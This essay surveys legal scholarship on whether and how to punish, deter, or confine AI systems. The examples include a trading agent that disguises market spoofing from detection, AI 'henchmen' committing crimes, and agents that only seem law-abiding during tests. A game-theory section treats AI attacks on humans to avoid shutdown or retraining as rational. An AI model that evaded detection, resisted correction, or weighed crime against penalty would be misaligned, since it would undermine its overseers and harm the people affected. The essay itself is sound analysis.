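*Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) opens with Random Darknet Shopper, an art project in which a program received $100 in bitcoin each week and bought things from an online marketplace for display in a Swiss gallery. Its purchases included Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, and in 2015 the police seized the program along with the goods. They later returned everything except the Ecstasy, and the prosecutor accepted that possessing the drug had been a reasonable way to start a public debate.

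That case leaves no responsibility gap, because prosecutors could have charged the people who supplied the bitcoin and ran the exhibition. Abbott and Sarch think nearly all crimes involving AI are like this. Existing law can also deal with some harm that nobody foresaw. If hackers use an AI to drain a fund and it unexpectedly shuts down a power grid, a legislature can make them liable for the blackout on the basis of the crime they did intend. In some places, a burglar who startles a homeowner into a fatal heart attack is already guilty of murder on the same principle.

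They focus on what they call Hard AI Crimes, a phrase Nerantzi and Sartor later used as a title. Suppose a university's shopping program buys course materials for new students. It learns from online discussions of engineering projects to order radioactive material, and students die. The programmers and the university had lawful aims and took reasonable care. In another example, two expert programmers each contribute sound code to a self-driving car, but the two pieces interact so that the car steers at people in striped shirts.

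Abbott and Sarch set aside cases in which a guilty person is hiding, such as the anonymous author of a computer virus, because that is an ordinary policing problem. In the remaining cases, either the people involved are too many or too remote for a court to trace the harm to any of them, or their lapses are too small to deserve prosecution. A determined investigator can nearly always find a programmer who was tired or a manager who set the wrong priority, but Abbott and Sarch argue that a state which treated every such lapse as a crime would have to pry into everything a software company does. A decent legal system will therefore leave some harm without a human offender, which matters for the view that only people and companies should answer for AI.

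On this view, a proposed punishment is justified only if it does some good, does not violate principles of justice such as the rule against punishing people more than they deserve, and has no better alternative.

### Guilt, intention and the voluntary act

The most obvious objection to punishing AI systems is that criminal law condemns only the guilty. For most crimes, a prosecutor must prove intention, knowledge or recklessness, which is impossible if software has no mental states. A more general worry is that an entity that cannot weigh reasons has done nothing that deserves condemnation, whatever the statute requires.

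A court could attribute a developer's intention to an AI system, just as it attributes an employee's intention to a company. But Abbott and Sarch point out that this would achieve little. If a developer had a guilty mind, the court can convict the developer, and in a Hard AI Crime nobody had a guilty mind, so there is none to attribute to the system.

A legislature could instead create strict liability offences, which require no guilty mind. The legal philosopher Antony Duff objects that such offences brand innocent people as wrongdoers. Abbott and Sarch reply that this injustice requires a victim, and a program without feelings or interests is not obviously one. But even strict liability requires a voluntary act. Reflexes and movements during sleep do not count as voluntary, and if software has no mind, perhaps everything it does is like a reflex. Abbott and Sarch propose avoiding this problem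 by basing liability on omissions. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal statutes, a defendant can be guilty of failing to do something that the law requires. A statute could give AI systems a duty to avoid certain kinds of harm, and a system that caused such harm would have failed in that duty.

A statute could probably be drafted this way, but it would defeat much of the purpose because, as Abbott and Sarch themselves point out, a conviction that requires neither fault nor a voluntary act does not express much condemnation.

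Their most interesting suggestion is to define mental states by what a system does. They use the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intention, in which someone who intends a result monitors progress and adjusts to keep the result on track. If a car keeps monitoring a pedestrian and changing course to make a collision more likely, it intends the collision in this sense. The trading agent fits this account well because it keeps moving its orders so that they stay near the market price but nobody fills them. Similarly, a system could be said to know a fact if it affirms the fact when asked, plans around it, and changes its plans on learning that it is false.

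Abbott and Sarch define culpability as showing too little regard for interests that the law protects. A company is culpable in this sense if it learns that its waste is seeping into a town's drinking water and carries on as before. An AI system might be too, if it could take human interests and legal rules into account but acted as if they hardly mattered.

This is a much better test than Hallevy's, but it oddly favors agents that have learned less. An agent that only ever received a profit signal has no regard for anyone because it was never trained to have any, and on this definition it is probably not culpable. A more sophisticated agent that had learned about market rules and broke them would be. Firms that wanted to protect their software from prosecution would therefore have a reason to teach it less. Abbott and Sarch also note that a prosecutor might convict a car whose code contained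 a readable rule to run down rude pedestrians, but not a car that did the same because of something hard to find in a neural network.

The German scholar Lasse Quarck, whose work Giannini summarises, argues that nobody can prove that humans have free will either, so guilt is something society assigns to settle the conflict a wrong has caused, and that society could assign guilt to an algorithm for the same reason. If that is right, the case for convicting an algorithm depends on whether a conviction would settle the conflict rather than on what goes on inside the machine. Experiments could test whether it would.

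### Why Abbott and Sarch decide against it

Abbott and Sarch find modest benefits in punishing AI systems. They doubt that punishment would deter the systems themselves, because in 2019 nobody designed them to respond to criminal penalties. (The next position holds that some agents could respond, and that penalties can work without anyone blaming them.) Punishment could still deter people, because the developers, owners and users of a valuable system have a reason to keep it from committing crimes if a court can destroy it. The other benefit is expressive, because the state can use an official condemnation to show victims that it takes their rights seriously. If the public sees AI systems as blameworthy, a legal system that never blames them may also lose the public's respect.

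Supporters of this view are not much troubled by the objection that destroying an AI system may hurt an innocent owner. They reply that prison also hurts an offender's children and a corporate fine hurts shareholders, and that a court can reduce the damage by ordering reprogramming instead of destruction.

Abbott and Sarch worry more about the legal changes that punishing AI systems would require. Courts would need a new doctrine of machine intention and expert witnesses to apply it. Legislatures would have to make AI systems legal persons, if only so that prosecutors could charge them. That might encourage people to see the systems as human and trust them too much, and an entity that begins with only duties may acquire rights later. On this last point, they cite the US Supreme Court's *Hobby Lobby* decision, which recognised a company's claim to religious belief.

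Their deciding reason is that holding human beings responsible can bring most of the same benefits. They propose that every AI system have a Responsible Person. For a commercial product this would be the manufacturer or supplier, and for other systems it would be the owner, or failing that the developer, then the user. New statutes would require that person to supervise the system and would make neglecting this duty a crime. When a company owns the system, the Responsible Person would have to be an executive, so that the company could not name a junior employee to take the blame. Hoel and Aguirre's similar proposal for machine-run companies would make it easier to use a hired figurehead.

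Abbott and Sarch's reasoning about deterrence is convincing. If punishing a machine works only by frightening its owner, the law may as well threaten the owner directly. The Responsible Person is a less complete answer to the cases they began with. An executive who supervised the shopping program properly would not be negligent, even though the students died. Abbott and Sarch could make the executive guilty regardless of care, but they have serious reservations about convicting blameless people and do not think Hard AI Crime is common enough to justify it. So in the hardest cases they accept that nobody is guilty and rely on civil law to compensate the victims.

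### Machines that can suffer and machines that cannot

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued against autonomous weapons on the grounds that a machine cannot suffer, so if such a weapon commits a war crime, there may be nobody whom a court can fittingly punish. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, published in The Gradient, responds by taking seriously the idea that the robots themselves could be morally responsible and fit for punishment. To the author's knowledge, nobody had answered the objection in that way before.

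Abbott and Sarch draw on the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's definition of punishment, which requires pain or other consequences "normally considered unpleasant". Because of the word "normally", a sanction can count as punishment even if the offender welcomes it. The mass murderer Anders Breivik wanted a prison sentence because it suited his political aims better than a finding of insanity, but his sentence was still a punishment. Switching off an AI system might likewise count, even if the system does not experience it as unpleasant.

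But Breivik lost his freedom whether or not he minded. A machine can be punished only if it too has something to lose, and philosophers disagree about what that requires. Philippa Foot held that things can be good or bad for a plant because of the functions that make up its way of life. In this minimal sense, an AI system is worse off when it stops working. Joel Feinberg denied that plants have interests, because interests depend on desires and aims, which in turn require something like belief. Abbott and Sarch leave the dispute open and suggest as a fallback that a court might convict an AI system without punishing it.

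Thin interests may be enough to meet the definition of punishment, but they don't support a retributive case for it, because something can have such interests, as a hedge might, without being able to deserve punishment.

Abbott and Sarch accept punishing AI only if it has no experiences. They concede that it would be unfair to inflict extreme suffering on animals merely to deter others, and that the same would apply to an AI that could feel pleasure and pain. Copying would make the unfairness worse, because a painful change to a model's weights would affect every instance that used them, including those that had served other customers and done no harm. Anyone with a copy of the model could also repeat the punishment. Judges would have trouble deciding what was proportionate, because an hour of distress in a thousand instances might count as one hour of punishment or a thousand.

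The capacity to suffer would not make an AI system guilty, just as a dog can suffer but cannot deserve prison. Retribution requires a system that can both be hurt and understand that it did wrong, and nobody can yet reliably test for either. Until that changes, courts do better with measures that make sense whether or not the system can suffer. A reversible suspension, for example, protects the public and is probably not cruel even if the system has feelings.

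### Satisfaction for victims

Mulligan's argument avoids most of these problems because it is about the victim. According to Giannini, Mulligan expects future robots to learn from experiences their makers never knew about, and to act in ways that even an expert who takes the algorithm apart can't explain. The robot would then be the legally relevant cause of the harm. Either it is as blameworthy as a human and deserves a penalty, or it is like a rock, to which the idea of deserving doesn't apply. Its moral status gives no one a reason to spare it in either case.

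Mulligan would revive noxal surrender, an old practice in which an owner hands the injured party whatever did the harm. The victim might then take the robot into an empty field and hit it with a baseball bat. Comparing robots only to humans or rocks leaves out animals, which are not blameworthy but which most people think it wrong to beat. Abbott and Sarch add that giving people revenge because they demand it comes close to mob justice, and that cruelty to lifelike robots might spread to how people treat each other.

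Fortune (2015) published a gentler version of the idea. In an imagined case, a judge orders that a robot that snatched a purse have its memory erased and serve the victim for a year. The victim is happy to have a free servant. The owner is annoyed at losing the robot for a year and then having to retrain it, but prefers this to prison. The victim's satisfaction comes from a year of valuable labour at the owner's expense, which is really compensation.

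Neither version would do much for the trading agent's victims, other traders who each paid slightly too much for some shares. They would probably want their money back, though many will never find out that they overpaid. The bank could also hand over a copy of the software for punishment and keep using the original.

*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies of whether people want to punish machines. The main study recruited 3,315 US residents online, and a replication with a demographically representative sample of 244 supported its findings. Each participant in the main study read about a harmful act in medicine or war. The offender was an AI program, a robot or a human, and was either fully autonomous or supervised by a human. Participants then rated how responsible the offender was, how much punishment it deserved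 and how aware it had been, on four-point scales that started at zero.

| Average rating | AI program or robot | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Deserved punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Awareness | 0.54 | 1.92 |

People wanted to punish machines even though they thought the machines were barely aware of what they had done, but they wanted to punish humans more. They also wanted to punish the people and companies behind the machines, such as the manufacturer and the supervisor.

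Lima and colleagues also asked whether punishing a machine would achieve anything, using a five-point scale where negative numbers meant disagreement. Participants mostly doubted that it would serve retribution (−0.89) or deter the machine from future offences (−0.75), but they agreed somewhat that it could reform the machine (0.55). They opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96), without which a machine cannot pay damages, and giving them physical independence (−0.55), which the researchers regard as a precondition for criminal punishment.

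The conflict is real, but the study does not show how strong it is. The participants read short invented stories and had lost nothing themselves. Only those who read about a machine had just answered questions about whether punishing it would work, which may explain part of the difference between the two groups. Participants who expected punishment to deter machines or serve retribution wanted more of it, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.28. Belief that punishment could reform machines had almost no correlation with wanting it (−0.02). People find rehabilitation, Hallevy's remaining aim, the most credible, but it does not seem to be why they want to punish.

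People who want to punish a machine may not feel better after doing so. In a series of experiments reported in *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm*, Eng and Yam found that people treat machines as wrongdoers and punish them accordingly, but get less of a sense of justice from it than from punishing a human. This counts against Mulligan, though not decisively, because in a Hard AI Crime there is no human offender to punish. The useful comparison would be between punishing the machine, fining the company and doing nothing. Researchers still know little about what satisfies people harmed by an AI system, and a fine on a distant company may also disappoint them.

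People may also be less eager to hit a robot with a baseball bat than Mulligan supposes. Rossmy, Völkel and colleagues (2020) gave 20 participants three ways to punish a robot, one of which was to break its leg bit by bit. The participants preferred the more abstract methods. But the robot had not injured any of them, and a real victim might be less restrained.

Communities have punished offenders without guilty minds. In 1386 a court at Falaise in Normandy had a sow executed for killing a child. In medieval England, if a man fell from a tree and died, the tree was forfeit as an accursed thing. According to an essay in the European Review of Books, the modern rule that only the culpable deserve blame was a victory of reason over an urge to blame more widely, which never went away and which robots are likely to provoke again. The animal trials may have let a village declare publicly that a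 death was a wrong and not just bad luck, and then regard the matter as closed. If so, they depended on people taking the ceremony seriously. Most participants in Lima and colleagues' study did not believe that punishing a machine would serve retribution, so a trial of the shopping program might strike the students' families as a farce. A public inquiry could establish how the students died and declare that their deaths should never have happened, without needing a defendant.

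## The view that AI agents can be deterred without being blamed

Abbott and Sarch doubted that penalties would deter AI systems, because nobody designed the systems to respond to them. Nerantzi and Sartor want their separate regime for machines to make deterrence work by having agents count a possible sanction against an action before they take it. Some scholars would go further and let AI agents own property, so that they have something to lose. Others reject this approach and would build agents that refuse to break the law, however much they would gain.

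### Intention without moral agency

The regime covers only harm that an agent causes intentionally. The trading agent qualifies because it chose manipulation as a means to profit.

Many economic offences depend on intention because the outward act is innocent. Taking someone's bicycle for a ride is theft only if the rider means to keep it. Traders cancel orders for good reasons, such as fresh news, so penalising every cancelled order would stop a lot of useful trading. Requiring intention limits penalties to conduct that they can change and spares useful activity that occasionally goes wrong.

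Intention doesn't make the trading agent a moral agent, so it still can't be guilty. Hegel objected that punishing people only to deter them treats them like dogs threatened with a stick, and fails to respect their honour and freedom. Nerantzi and Sartor accept this objection for people, but reply that the trading agent has no honour or freedom to respect. Their reply would need reconsidering if an AI system could suffer.

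### Becker's criminal and Posner's sanction

The idea of a sanction as a cost comes from economics. In the late 1960s Gary Becker argued that criminals have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. In his theory, people commit a crime when they expect to gain more from it than they lose. The expected loss is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it, so a severe penalty that the state rarely imposes can deter as well as a mild one that it imposes often.

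Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, used this approach to explain why criminal penalties should be higher than damages. A factory that has to pay for the harm its pollution does will keep running only if its products are worth more than that harm, which is what society wants. Theft and market manipulation produce nothing useful, so the ideal amount of them is zero. The penalty for them should therefore exceed both the offender's gain and the victim's loss.

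The theory describes human criminals poorly. People misjudge risks, and many obey the law because they think crime is wrong. It can also lead to unjust penalties, such as a very harsh one for a minor offence that the police seldom detect. Nerantzi and Sartor accept these criticisms but think they don't apply to a machine that actually maximises a numerical goal and has no rights. They call such a machine a *machina economica*, after *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational person of economic theory.

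Such a machine needs a utility function, which scores every outcome in one unit so that the machine can compare unlike things. Suppose a sales agent could earn an extra €20,000 by raising a price but would lose 15 percentage points of market share, each of which its utility function values at €2,000. The loss comes to €30,000, so the agent doesn't raise the price. It would include a fine in the same calculation.

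### The trading agent's calculation

Nerantzi and Sartor work through an example with a trading agent. Lawful trading earns it 2 units. Manipulation earns 10 if nobody detects it, and 8 if somebody does, because detection costs 2 in lost reputation. The chance of detection is 0.2, so the expected value of manipulation is:

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6

This is much more than 2, and the agent manipulates the market. Now suppose detection also brings a sanction of 100. The detected outcome drops from 8 to −92, and manipulation is worth:

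0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−92) = −10.4

The agent now prefers to trade lawfully. A smaller sanction would have been enough. A sanction of S lowers the expected value of manipulation by 0.2 × S, so the two choices are equally good when:

9.6 − 0.2 × S = 2, which gives S = 38

Any sanction above 38 deters this agent. A sanction of 10, equal to the entire gain, would not, because manipulation would still be worth 7.6. To make manipulation unprofitable, the penalty must offset what the agent gains the four times out of five when it isn't caught.

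The result depends heavily on the chance of detection. If everything else in the example stays the same, the break-even sanction changes as follows:

| Chance of detection | Break-even sanction |
|---|---|
| 50% | 14 |
| 20% | 38 |
| 10% | 78 |
| 5% | 158 |
| 1% | 798 |

A sanction of 100 no longer deters the agent when the chance of detection falls below about 8%. In Nerantzi and Sartor's model, the agent can predict this chance but can't influence it, which is the model's least realistic assumption. Suppose the agent could spend 1 unit on a disguise that cuts the chance of detection from 20% to 5%. Without a sanction, the disguise would save only 0.3 in expected reputational loss, so the agent would have no reason to buy it. With a sanction of 100, the agent could buy the disguise, manipulate the market and expect to make 3.9, almost twice what it would earn lawfully. The risk that a sanction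 would lead an agent to hide its manipulation is realistic, since a trading model has already learned to disguise its spoofing.

Deterrence also depends on the size of the gain. With a 20% chance of detection and a sanction of 100, manipulation becomes worthwhile again once the gain exceeds 22.4. Nerantzi and Sartor see some merit in letting a large enough benefit outweigh the sanction. Criminal law excuses some acts in emergencies, such as breaking into a cabin to survive a blizzard, and a machine without moral understanding could recognise such emergencies only roughly, by detecting an unusually large benefit. They admit that this proxy is imperfect. It is a bad proxy for a trading agent, because the agent's utility function counts only its user's interests. The agent would treat a hugely profitable fraud as an emergency and give no weight to a stranger's life.

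A better reason for them not to make the sanction enormous is that enforcers make mistakes. An agent that feared a ruinous penalty would avoid lawful trades that an investigator might mistake for manipulation.

### Who writes in the cost

Passing a law doesn't change an agent's utility function, so somebody has to add the expected sanction to it. Nerantzi and Sartor give this job to the firm that deploys the agent. If suitable technology exists, the firm would have a duty to maintain some mechanism that keeps the agent within the law. Nerantzi and Sartor leave open whether a firm that fails to do so should be criminally liable.

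A requirement to build a cost into an agent's objective is mainly a duty on the humans who design it, much like a rule that lorries must have speed limiters. The cost can work even if no court ever fines anyone, as Byrd's spoofing penalty did in a simulation without courts. Nerantzi and Sartor themselves say that the cost is not strictly a punishment, and even "sanction" is a loose term for it, since nobody takes anything away from the agent.

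Whether firms would do this voluntarily depends on what they stand to lose. If the firm has to pay 100 when a regulator detects manipulation, it wants its agent to take the fine into account. If the law fines nobody because nobody had a guilty mind, the firm can expect 9.6 by leaving that number out and only 2 by putting it in. The proposal therefore needs some form of human liability to work. Nerantzi and Sartor allow for this, since they would keep existing criminal law for the people involved and suggest that users might have to pay regardless of fault. Their proposal is still useful to the human-only view, because it gives a court something definite to look for when deciding whether a firm took enough care.

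Nerantzi and Sartor acknowledged in 2024 that machines of the kind they describe were rare and mostly confined to laboratories and universities. An agent built on a language model usually has no explicit utility function in which a programmer could enter a fine of 100. Its developer could penalise breaches during training or mention the fine in the agent's instructions, but only experiments can show whether either changes the agent's behaviour.

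### Giving the agent something to lose

A more ambitious version of this view would let the agent bear the loss itself. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that under present law, threatening a powerful AI system with penalties would be pointless. The system is its owner's property, and an owner who finds that the system has different goals will want to retrain or replace it. A system that expects this has nothing more to lose by breaking the law, much as a further penalty means little to someone who already faces execution.

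In the prisoner's dilemma between humans and AI systems, attacking means trying to disempower the other side permanently. Shutting down or retraining an AI system counts as an attack by humans. The table lists the AI systems' payoff first.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If the other side attacks, attacking back yields 1,000 instead of nothing. If the other side is peaceful, attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000. Both sides therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. The argument holds for any numbers in the same order.

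The obvious remedy is to give AI systems some basic protection, such as a right not to be deleted. Humans could still make a system work for them nearly all the time. Its payoff from obeying would rise from zero to 1,500, while humans would get 3,500. The system would then do better by obeying than by attacking, and humans would do better by exploiting it than by leaving it alone.

Salib and Goldstein show that this peace is fragile. If an attack on a peaceful opponent yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, there is not enough to satisfy both sides, because the AI system needs more than 1,000 to prefer obeying and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the system alone. Humans also cannot credibly promise to keep honouring the protection as AI systems become more capable.

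Salib and Goldstein prefer to give AI systems property and contract rights, along with a right to sue, because basic protections mostly move value from one side to the other, whereas trade creates more of it. For example, humans might provide computing power in return for a cure for a deadly cancer, and both sides would be better off. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach. Peace depends instead on the prospect of many ordinary deals, which a war would end.

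With the payoffs in the table, future trade would have to be worth more than 2,000 to each side to make peace better than a surprise attack. If trade raises only the value of peace, the two sides would also need some trust to rule out mutual attack, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking.

Owning property would also make ordinary penalties effective against AI systems. A system with savings and valuable contracts could lose them in court, as a company can, so it would have a reason to avoid fraud even if it did not understand why fraud is wrong. This is deterrence without blame in a fuller sense than Nerantzi and Sartor's, because the loss is real and nobody has to write it into the system's objective.

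AI systems might use their wealth to become more dangerous. Salib and Goldstein think the incentive to keep trading would usually outweigh this risk, but that depends on humans continuing to have something worth buying. They argue that humans could have something to sell even if AI systems became better at everything, because an AI system's time might be so valuable that it would pay people to do the less valuable work. This is a good argument that some trade would continue, but peace depends on that trade being worth more to an AI system than the land and energy humans use, and the argument doesn't establish that.

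### Arrested ships and empty accounts

Leibo and colleagues make a more modest proposal for agents like the one that keeps paying for its own servers after its owner dies. They would give such an agent only part of legal personhood, so that it could be sanctioned without having a right to vote. Their precedent is maritime law. A ship's owner may be in another country or hidden behind a chain of shell companies, so a court can arrest the ship itself. If nobody defends it and settles the claim, the court can sell the ship or its cargo to pay the victim. A court might similarly seize an agent's working capital or "arrest" its software.

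Arresting a ship puts pressure on an owner who wants it back. Otherwise, the ship can be sold to raise money. Neither effect depends on deterring the ship. The precedent therefore supports seizing an agent's assets, but it is not evidence that fear of seizure would make the agent behave better.

The proposal's material sanctions, especially forced payment for computing power and the bank account that deactivates when empty, are more relevant to deterrence. An agent under these rules would need money to keep running. Suppose it has 300 units and spends 10 a day on servers. A fine of 200 would reduce its remaining time from 30 days to 10, unless it earned more. If its goal would take another month, it would have a strong reason to avoid the fine.

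But an agent that will finish its task tonight has no such reason. Nor does an agent with one day's money left, which may have more to gain from a fraud than to lose from any fine. So these sanctions would work best on prosperous agents with long-term plans, and they would fail if an agent could find free computing power elsewhere.

### Agents built to refuse

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI* (2025), reject the idea that an agent should obey the law only when doing so is advantageous. They consider what an agent loyal to its principal, the person it works for, should do when a crime would benefit that person. An "AI henchman" commits the crime if the expected gain is worth the risk. It may obey many laws for tactical reasons, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. It could also be a better accomplice than a human, because it has no selfish reason to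 betray its principal for a lighter sentence, and its memory may be erasable.

A law-following AI would refuse to commit a crime. O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to impose duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights or making them legal persons. Older proposals of this kind required programmers to translate each law into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because current models can read statutes and court decisions and reason about them.

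In 1897, the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who cares about the law only because of the consequences he might face. Nerantzi and Sartor refer to him and think an agent like this is acceptable if the penalties are right. O'Keefe and colleagues also refer to him, as the model of the henchman they want to keep out of important jobs.

O'Keefe and colleagues' strongest example against this view is a US president in 2032 who secretly orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate an election rival. The president may be immune from prosecution. A human officer might refuse the order out of conscience or fear of prison, but an AI henchman, which worries only about getting its boss into trouble, may have no reason to refuse. Increasing the official penalty would not help, because the agent would expect nobody to be punished. For this reason, O'Keefe and colleagues are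 keenest to require law-following agents in government, where they would make agents pass a test before deployment. They are less sure which advance checks private companies should face.

Kolt connects this dispute to an older one in legal philosophy. The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin saw laws as commands backed by the threat of something unpleasant. In the twentieth century, H.L.A. Hart argued that people in a well-functioning legal system also take an "internal point of view", accepting the rules as standards for judging their own and other people's conduct. An AI agent with this attitude would obey even when nobody was watching, and it might respect a law's purpose as well as its wording.

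Kolt illustrates the second advantage with an example from the security researcher Bruce Schneier. Someone gives an AI all the world's financial information and regulations, and tells it to make the "maximum profit legally". It might find loopholes so strange that nobody notices them. A sanction can't deter this, because nobody knows there is anything to penalise and the conduct may be technically legal. But an agent that strictly followed the letter of the law would exploit the same loopholes, and only one that cared about the rules' purpose would hold back.

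It is unclear whether anyone can build such an agent. Kolt points out that developers already struggle to make agents follow instructions reliably, and that agents tend to find shortcuts to a good score, so one that seemed to accept the law might only have learned to pass the test. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that an agent's inner attitude doesn't matter if it acts like someone who accepts the law. That is enough in situations that resemble the tests, but an agent that had only learned to look law-abiding might behave quite differently in unfamiliar ones.

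Law-following agents are also at a commercial disadvantage, because some customers would prefer an agent that is willing to break the law for them. So this proposal, like Nerantzi and Sartor's, needs a legal duty on the people who make or use the agents.

### Choosing between costs and rules

Nerantzi and Sartor agree that a rule-following machine, which they call a *machina legalis*, is feasible. They still think it makes sense to design sanctions for a machine that weighs costs. One reason is that such a machine can use a single mechanism for making money and obeying the law, while a rule-following machine needs a second module that overrides its calculations. However, the saving is small, because the agent must identify a trade as spoofing before it can assign the trade an expected cost of 20. Once it can do that, forbidding the trade takes very little extra machinery.

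Another reason is that some breaches of civil law are beneficial. Under a doctrine that US law generally accepts, a company may break a contract and pay damages if that is more efficient than performing it. An agent that never broke a contract would miss these opportunities, but an agent that followed the rule "perform the contract or pay the damages" would not. This rule may even be better than weighing the expected cost of a breach. Suppose a breach would gain the agent's user 6 and cost the other party 10, and there is a 50% chance that the user will have to pay damages. The expected cost to the user is 5, so an agent that weighs expected costs would break the contract, although the two parties together would be 4 worse off.

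Nerantzi and Sartor also argue that the law has to deal with bad men as well as good ones, and that the same will be true of machines. O'Keefe and colleagues have a good answer, which is that nobody can choose what other people are like, but people do design AI agents and can refuse to deploy bad ones. Some people will deploy lawless agents anyway, but a criminal who doesn't bother to give an agent rules won't bother to give it artificial costs either. The argument from the bad man therefore supports real penalties, on the user or on an agent with its own property, but gives little support to costs that somebody has to program into the agent.

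One clear advantage of weighing penalties is that it can handle doubt about whether an act breaks a rule. If breaking a rule carried an infinite penalty, a trading agent would have to avoid every order that had even a one-in-a-million chance of counting as manipulation, and it would hardly trade at all. O'Keefe and colleagues are open to letting law-following agents take some legal risks. One option they discuss is for the agent to predict how a court would rule, as long as it ignores the possibility of bribing the judge or hiding the evidence.

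Their exception suggests a way to combine the two approaches. An agent could weigh the chance that an action is illegal but ignore the chance that nobody will find out. An honest trader does much the same. She takes advice on a doubtful order and sometimes goes ahead, but she never places a plainly illegal order just because the regulator is unlikely to catch it. An agent that reasoned this way would also gain nothing by disguising itself.

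Nerantzi and Sartor suggest a hybrid in which the machine treats the most serious crimes, such as homicide, as absolutely forbidden and counts a large penalty against lesser ones. Deliberate market manipulation probably belongs with the forbidden acts, even though it is far less serious than homicide. They say its ideal rate is zero, and a firm that can program its agent to subtract 100 for spoofing can just as easily program it not to spoof.

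## The view that dangerous AI systems should be confined or switched off

A firm can try to program its agent not to spoof and fail. The fourth position addresses that case by removing the agent's ability to do harm. A regulator might cut the trading agent off from the exchange, confine it to a sandbox where its orders reach only a simulated market, or make the firm suspend it. This stops the spoofing whether or not the agent intended it or a fine would have deterred it.

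Incapacitation works even on an offender that has no guilt, fear or assets, so it suits machines better than any other purpose of sanctions. Even Hallevy, who supports trying machines in court, would resort to it if retraining failed.

Mistakenly confining an AI system also does less harm than mistakenly imprisoning a person. Imprisoning a harmless person is a grave wrong because they can't get those years back, whereas suspending a harmless trading program costs its owner some profit, assuming the program has no feelings. But incapacitation doesn't compensate traders who have already overpaid, and a bank could replace the program with another that is just as bad. It also fails if the program can act outside its sandbox or somebody runs another copy elsewhere.

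### Confinement without a crime

The law already confines people who have done nothing wrong. Health authorities can quarantine a traveller who has a dangerous infection, and a court can commit a severely mentally ill person who is likely to hurt someone. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, model the switching off of a dangerous AI system on these measures. Danger rather than blame justifies the confinement, so the justification ends when the danger does. A prison sentence, by contrast, reflects the offence and may continue long after the prisoner has become harmless.

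Confinement on these terms is not punishment, because it does not condemn. If the system has broken no rule, the confinement is not a sanction either. The US Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), which Alexander and Simon cite. A Kansas law allowed the state to confine certain sex offenders after they had served their sentences, if a mental abnormality made them likely to offend again. By five votes to four, the Court upheld the law and ruled that the confinement was not punishment, since its aim was neither retribution nor deterrence. The dissenters thought it was punishment, partly because Kansas had put off treating Leroy Hendricks until his sentence was over.

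The dissenters' concern also applies to machines. If a regulator ordered the trading agent deleted when a spoofing detector would have made it safe, safety could not be the regulator's only reason.

Suspending an AI system differs from quarantine because an infected traveller usually recovers while isolated, but a suspended program does not change by itself. Unless someone changes the program, its permissions or its surroundings, it will be as dangerous when it restarts as it was when it stopped. The suspension would then have to continue indefinitely, or it would only postpone the harm.

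Another difference is how much proof the authorities should need. For civil commitment, the Supreme Court has required "clear and convincing" evidence since *Addington v. Texas* (1979). That is less than a criminal conviction needs but more than a bare probability, because a person's liberty is at stake. For a program without rights, a regulator could simply weigh the costs. Suppose the agent's lawful trading is worth 2 a day to society as a whole, while its manipulation would do net harm of 10 a day. If p is the chance that it is manipulating the market, letting it continue is worth:

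(1 − p) × 2 − p × 10 = 2 − 12p

This is negative once p exceeds one in six. The regulator should therefore suspend the agent on evidence much too weak to convict anyone.

If danger alone justifies confinement, an AI system can be confined before it causes harm. Alexander and Simon admit that confining AI systems on the basis of predictions may be the most controversial part of their proposal. Their precedents include no-fly lists and COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend, and both are also controversial. Predictions about software could rest on better evidence than predictions about people, because an investigator can test many copies of the same agent, but the results mean little if the agent behaves differently during tests.

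### The company sentenced to prison

An American judge, Robert Doumar, once tried to imprison a company, even though a company has no body. Allegheny Bottling Company, which bottled Pepsi in parts of Virginia and Maryland, had fixed prices with the local Coca-Cola bottler between 1982 and 1985. Doumar estimated that the two companies had gained at least $10 million to $12 million from this, but the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, then capped fines for companies at $1 million.

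In his sentencing opinion in *United States v. Allegheny Bottling Co*, Doumar (1988) recalled the old complaint that a corporation has "no soul to be damned, and no body to be kicked". He thought a corporation could still be imprisoned, because "imprisonment simply means restraint". Courts in civil cases had found that people could be falsely imprisoned without being put in a cell or even touched, and a person under house arrest with an electronic tag is imprisoned too.

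He then asked the local US marshal, whose office enforces federal court orders, whether he could imprison the company. The marshal said yes, because he regularly restrained companies for the bankruptcy court. He could close the plant and guard it, or let employees come and go while preventing certain sales. The second option is much like a sandbox, in which a program keeps running but cannot do particular things.

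Doumar sentenced the company to three years' imprisonment and the maximum fine. He said he could have all its facilities padlocked for the full three years, but did not expect that to happen, according to The Economist's *Jail term for firm* (1988). He suspended the prison term and $50,000 of the fine, and put the company on probation. One condition was that it provide four executives or other employees for full-time community service, two for two years and two for one year. Each had to be "of comparable salary and stature" to a particular executive involved in the price-fixing, but could be someone who had played no part in it.

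A court can imprison an entity without a body only by restraining the people and property through which it acts, which harms those people. Padlocking the plants would have left the bottling workers idle. It would also have hurt PepsiCo, which had bought the franchise in 1985 but had taken no part in the scheme. Shoppers would have lost out too, because the two bottlers together sold at least 60% of the soft drinks in these markets, and closing one would have sent many of its customers to its co-conspirator. Confining the trading agent would similarly harm others. The bank would lose income and its clients would lose a service, while the agent might lose nothing it valued.

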